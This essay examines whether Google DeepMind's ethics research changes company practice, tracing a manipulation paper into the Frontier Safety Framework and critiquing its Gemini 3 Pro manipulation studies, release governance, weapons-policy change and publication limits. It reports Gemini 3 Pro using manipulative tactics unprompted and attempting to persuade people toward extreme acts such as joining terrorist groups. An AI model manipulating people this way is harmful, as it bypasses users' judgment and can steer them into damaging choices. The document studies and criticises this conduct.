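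The safety researchers don't appear to have answered Lazar and Nelson in print, though the 2025 plan offers grounds for a reply. Shah and colleagues need a word for a system that acts against its makers, but having one doesn't commit them to the view that the makers are always right. They also argue that techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets would help governments regulate what models do. For example, a law requiring assistants to disclose commissions would achieve little if no developer could make an assistant comply.

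This is a good argument for the research, but it doesn't make the results neutral. Until a government passes such a law, the developer chooses the target, and better techniques mainly increase the developer's control. Lazar and Nelson's complaint therefore applies more strongly to the institutions that use technical safety research than to the research itself.

Other critics object to widening the word "safety" at all. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who thinks it absurd to use one term both for preventing threats to civilisation and for deciding who appears in computer-generated pictures of car mechanics. He suggests that the confusion benefits people preoccupied with diversity. His example makes the wider agenda look sillier than it is, since that agenda also covers wrongful arrests and bad medical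 advice. But he is right that one label can hide very different activities. A company could report a large "safety" budget and spend nearly all of it on reducing offensive language, or on preventing hypothetical catastrophes. Publishing separate figures would help outsiders more than agreeing on a definition.

Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict over priorities and solutions, but finds significant overlap in what people want from AI and proposes studying systems together with the people and institutions around them. Tests like Irregular's would be a practical place to start. Engineers could work out how to keep a model inside the test environment, while ethicists and lawyers drafted a binding rule for all developers about whom to tell when it gets out.

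## How much has the research changed what the company does?

A company can fund and publish ethics research without changing what it does. DeepMind's research could have influenced published ideas, how the company trains models, its rules for releasing them, or its strategy, and each kind of influence would leave different evidence.

Influence on published ideas shows up in citations and borrowed definitions. Influence on training would show up in a model's guidelines and in the tests engineers run while they build it. Influence on release rules would show up in a commitment not to release a model that fails a standard taken from the research. A model that Google had delayed or altered for that reason would be better evidence. Influence on strategy is the hardest to check because executives decide in private what to build and which customers to accept. Outsiders would need internal records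 or an executive's account.

DeepMind's ethics research has clearly influenced other organizations. MIT's AI Risk Repository started from DeepMind's risk taxonomy, and Anthropic, a competitor, drew on DeepMind's Sparrow rules for Claude's first constitution. The research's influence on Google's own models is harder to trace, and the best-documented case is the work on manipulation.

### From a paper to a threshold

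In April 2024, the same month as the assistants report, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues published *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Its 20 authors included the philosophers Keeling and Vallor and the technical safety researchers Kenton and Everitt.

They distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his children will suffer unless he changes his pension provider today. The pressure bypasses his judgment, so it wrongs him even if he ignores it. If he switches and loses money, the outcome harms him as well.

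Seventeen months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the lowest levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could cause such harm. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

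The company's own documents connect the paper to the threshold. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the addition "builds on and operationalizes" DeepMind's research on how AI manipulates people. In a copy of the post stored on Longterm Wiki's *Google DeepMind* page, that sentence links to the 2024 paper. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) named the same paper as the basis for its analysis of manipulation risks.

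The research supplied definitions and tests, but it is less clear whether it also persuaded the company to have a threshold. Google may instead have been responding to a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess, and Google agreed to sign it weeks before adding the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the code's safety chapter, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a harmful manipulation category. But OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework in April 2025, so companies did not all see manipulation as an obvious addition. The research may have made Google readier to add the threshold, but no public document establishes that.

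### What the manipulation studies found

Before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, its researchers tested whether the model could change people's minds. They recruited 610 people in Britain: 421 talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers recorded participants' opinions before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a relevant cause.

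Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures but did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were not close to the level that would trigger an alert, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave a much fuller account the following March. Canfer Akbulut had led the chapter on human-like design in the assistants report, and Weidinger and El-Sayed also worked on the new paper, so the researchers who had described the harm were now measuring it. The team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

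Some participants read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

| Subject | Decision | Ways to act on it | Chatbot compared with cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition; donate part of a bonus | More people moved towards its side and signed; no significant effect on donations |
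| Finance | Split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | See an adviser; invest a small bonus | More people moved towards its side and invested; no significant effect on seeing an adviser |
| Health | Choose between two fictitious supplements | See an adviser; give up a bonus for a trial | More people switched sides if it had orders to manipulate; no significant effect on behaviour |

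In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, and 8.8 per cent did even when it was not. But the version told to use them was not significantly more successful on policy, and in the health studies the version not told to was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held.

Some tactics may have backfired. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be swayed by the model, while those who heard it disparage other people were more likely to be. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The model might also have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

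Another limitation is that the studies measure how well a model with a hidden aim persuades people, whether by fair or unfair means. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure of success "persuasive efficacy". A participant who moves money into the risky fund because the chatbot explained its past returns counts the same as one who moves it because the chatbot frightened her about missing out. In finance, where the model did best, part of the effect may have come from people understanding the choice better after a conversation than after reading cards.

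Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. This casts some doubt on the test Google published when it released Gemini 3 Pro, since all its participants were in Britain and the company sells the model in many other countries.

### What the threshold leaves out

The 2024 paper treated manipulation as harmful even when it fails, but the framework counts only outcomes, because it assesses what a model is capable of causing. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. Under the framework, the increase didn't count against the model because the company saw no evidence that it had become better at changing minds. Google DeepMind released the model and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore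 further safeguards.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), an outside group, were more worried. For *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, they asked leading models to persuade people to do things that almost everyone considers wrong, such as joining a terrorist group. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90 per cent of cases on its low reasoning setting, compared with 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate fell to about 25 per cent on the high setting, so Gemini 3 Pro was not always worse than its predecessor, but its competitors' results show that Google could have done much better.

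This test measures whether the model is willing to try, not whether it succeeds. Google checks extremist content separately. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and reported a low rate of overtly harmful answers. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing how many of those prompts asked the model to persuade anyone.

Kowal and colleagues also criticise Google's comparison of the two Gemini models as too small. Suppose 100 people who disagree with the old model talk to it, and another 100 who disagree with the new model talk to that one. If 10 people in the first group and 18 in the second change sides, the odds of changing sides are roughly twice as high with the new model, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the models were equally persuasive. With 1,000 people in each group, the same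 percentages would leave little doubt that the new model was more persuasive. Kowal and colleagues think Gemini 3 Pro probably is more persuasive than its predecessor, but Google's data are compatible both with that and with no change.

The threshold covers misuse by outsiders who want to cause harm, but not a developer that profits from steering its own users, like the developer of Ruth's assistant.

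If a model did reach the threshold, Google would have to add safeguards, present evidence that they were adequate, and then get approval for the release from "the appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April update, is slightly stricter because it turns several of the 2025 version's examples into requirements. It also adds lower warning levels for some risks, though not for manipulation. But its section on governance is one paragraph long and doesn't identify who decides. The decision-makers are allowed to consider that a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, which makes the rule easier to satisfy when competition is intense.

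Google wrote these rules and can change them, and its record on other promises about releases is mixed. In March 2025 it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke commitments it had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay (Nolan, 2025). Research did enter a release rule through the manipulation threshold, but no model is known to have reached that threshold, so nobody outside the company has seen whether it would stop a release.

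### Traces in Gemini's documents

Other work by DeepMind's ethicists has had less visible effects on the company. Google's first technical report on Gemini, published in December 2023, cites the 2021 risk taxonomy as one of the sources for its impact assessments.

Google took a testing method from the research on human-like design. To measure how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics, it had a second chatbot play a user who was trying to make a decision. The technique comes from a 2025 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who used simulated users to count how often chatbots behaved as if they were human, for example by claiming feelings. However, Google's Gemini 3 Pro safety report sets no limit on how human the model may seem.

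That report covers five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment. None includes a test of whether Gemini favours Google over the user, or the user over everyone else, so the assistants report's central idea is missing. The model card for a later version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies.

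Google may use the ethicists' work in ways outsiders can't see. It doesn't appear to have published a description of Gemini's intended behaviour as detailed as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, and it doesn't publish the full instructions it gives raters. The clearest public case of DeepMind's ethicists helping to train a chatbot is still Sparrow, a research prototype.

### Legitimacy without power

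Critics say a company is "ethics washing" when it talks about ethics to look responsible or to avoid regulation. Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, warned in 2018 that companies were offering ethical commitments as an alternative to law. On this view, the researchers' sincerity doesn't matter much. Gabriel can argue in good faith that AI must be justifiable to everyone it affects, and hiring him will make his employer look more trustworthy even if the company never consults those people.

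A related criticism, corporate capture, concerns the whole field. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise protests at Google before she left, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that a few companies control the computing power and data that AI research needs. They can therefore influence which questions researchers ask, including at universities, without censoring anyone. Philosophers need less computing power than engineers do, but companies may still influence them by paying their salaries.

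The best-known case at Google involved Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its Ethical AI team, which was separate from DeepMind. In December 2020 she lost her job after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later, DeepMind published its taxonomy, which covers many of the same dangers and cites her paper. So Google did not suppress the subject altogether, though its staff had learned that publishing on it could be risky.

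In 2020 the philosopher and lawyer Elettra Bietti objected to both ethics washing and what she called "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse it. A good argument is still good if Google paid for it, and critics can use it against Google. Mr Doyle and Ruth could both appeal to Gabriel and Keeling's account of claims if Google's assistant treated them badly. But this doesn't answer the critics' complaint that the people who make the arguments have no power.

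Defenders of company research reply that insiders see systems early, while there is still time to change them. The manipulation studies support the point about early access. Google's researchers tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, whereas Kowal and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about three months after its release. But there is no public evidence that the insiders' findings changed the model before users got it. They might have prevented worse behaviour that nobody outside ever saw, though a company whose researchers had no influence could make the same claim.

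Interviews with people doing ethics work in technology companies help explain which research changes what a company does. Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, including Andrew Smart of Google, conducted such interviews for a 2023 paper. They found that these workers struggled to get attention when product launches came first, had difficulty expressing ethics in the numbers their companies rewarded, and lost useful contacts whenever managers reorganised teams. Manipulation research suited this environment unusually well because it produced an odds ratio that a release team could compare with a threshold. Nobody has produced a similar number for whether an assistant treats its user, its developer and society fairly, which may be one reason the release rules don't cover it.

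### Weapons, papers and reorganisations

The company's strategy provides a harder test, because ethical advice is most likely to matter there when it costs money.

In 2018, after protests over its Project Maven contract with the US Department of Defense, Google published a set of AI principles and did not renew the contract, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The principles included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025).

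Hassabis and James Manyika defended the change in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should cooperate to support national security. That is a serious moral position, and many philosophers would accept that a democracy may arm itself. But Google now judges case by case whether its oversight is good enough, whereas the old rule prohibited certain uses whatever their benefits.

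Manyika, who had a part in the decision, had been a fellow of the 2017 ethics unit, which was supposed to study autonomous weapons, and a co-author of the assistants report. His career shows that someone close to this research could reach the top of the company, but not that the research guided the decision. Neither Google nor its ethicists appear to have said whether the ethicists were consulted. Gabriel and his co-authors had argued for years that people affected by AI should have a say in the principles that govern it. Google changed its own principles without any such public process, which is fairly strong evidence that the argument had not become company practice.

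Two months later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and several rounds of approval. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

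The restrictions seem to have been aimed mainly at commercially valuable research, and they did not stop the ethicists from publishing. In 2026 Akbulut and colleagues reported that Gemini sometimes manipulates people without being told to, and Bales and Gabriel published on machine consciousness, an awkward subject for a company that sells chatbots. But Google's published manipulation studies all compare Gemini with flashcards or an earlier Gemini. Kowal and colleagues did compare it with Claude and GPT, and it did badly. Google may have an innocent reason for not making that comparison, such as the cost of testing more models on thousands of people, but if the reports about the restrictions are accurate, outsiders can't assume that the company would have published an unfavourable result.

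Reorganisations in 2026 have made it harder still to tell how much authority the researchers have. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, as part of an overhaul of its research strategy. A Nobel Prize didn't protect that team, so publishing ethics papers probably won't protect the ethics researchers. The plan to move responsibility staff into Google's lobbying and policy division followed in August. Their new managers' main job is to defend the company's interests before governments. The framework doesn't name who approves a release, so outsiders can't tell whether the move took that decision away from anyone who had been willing to refuse.
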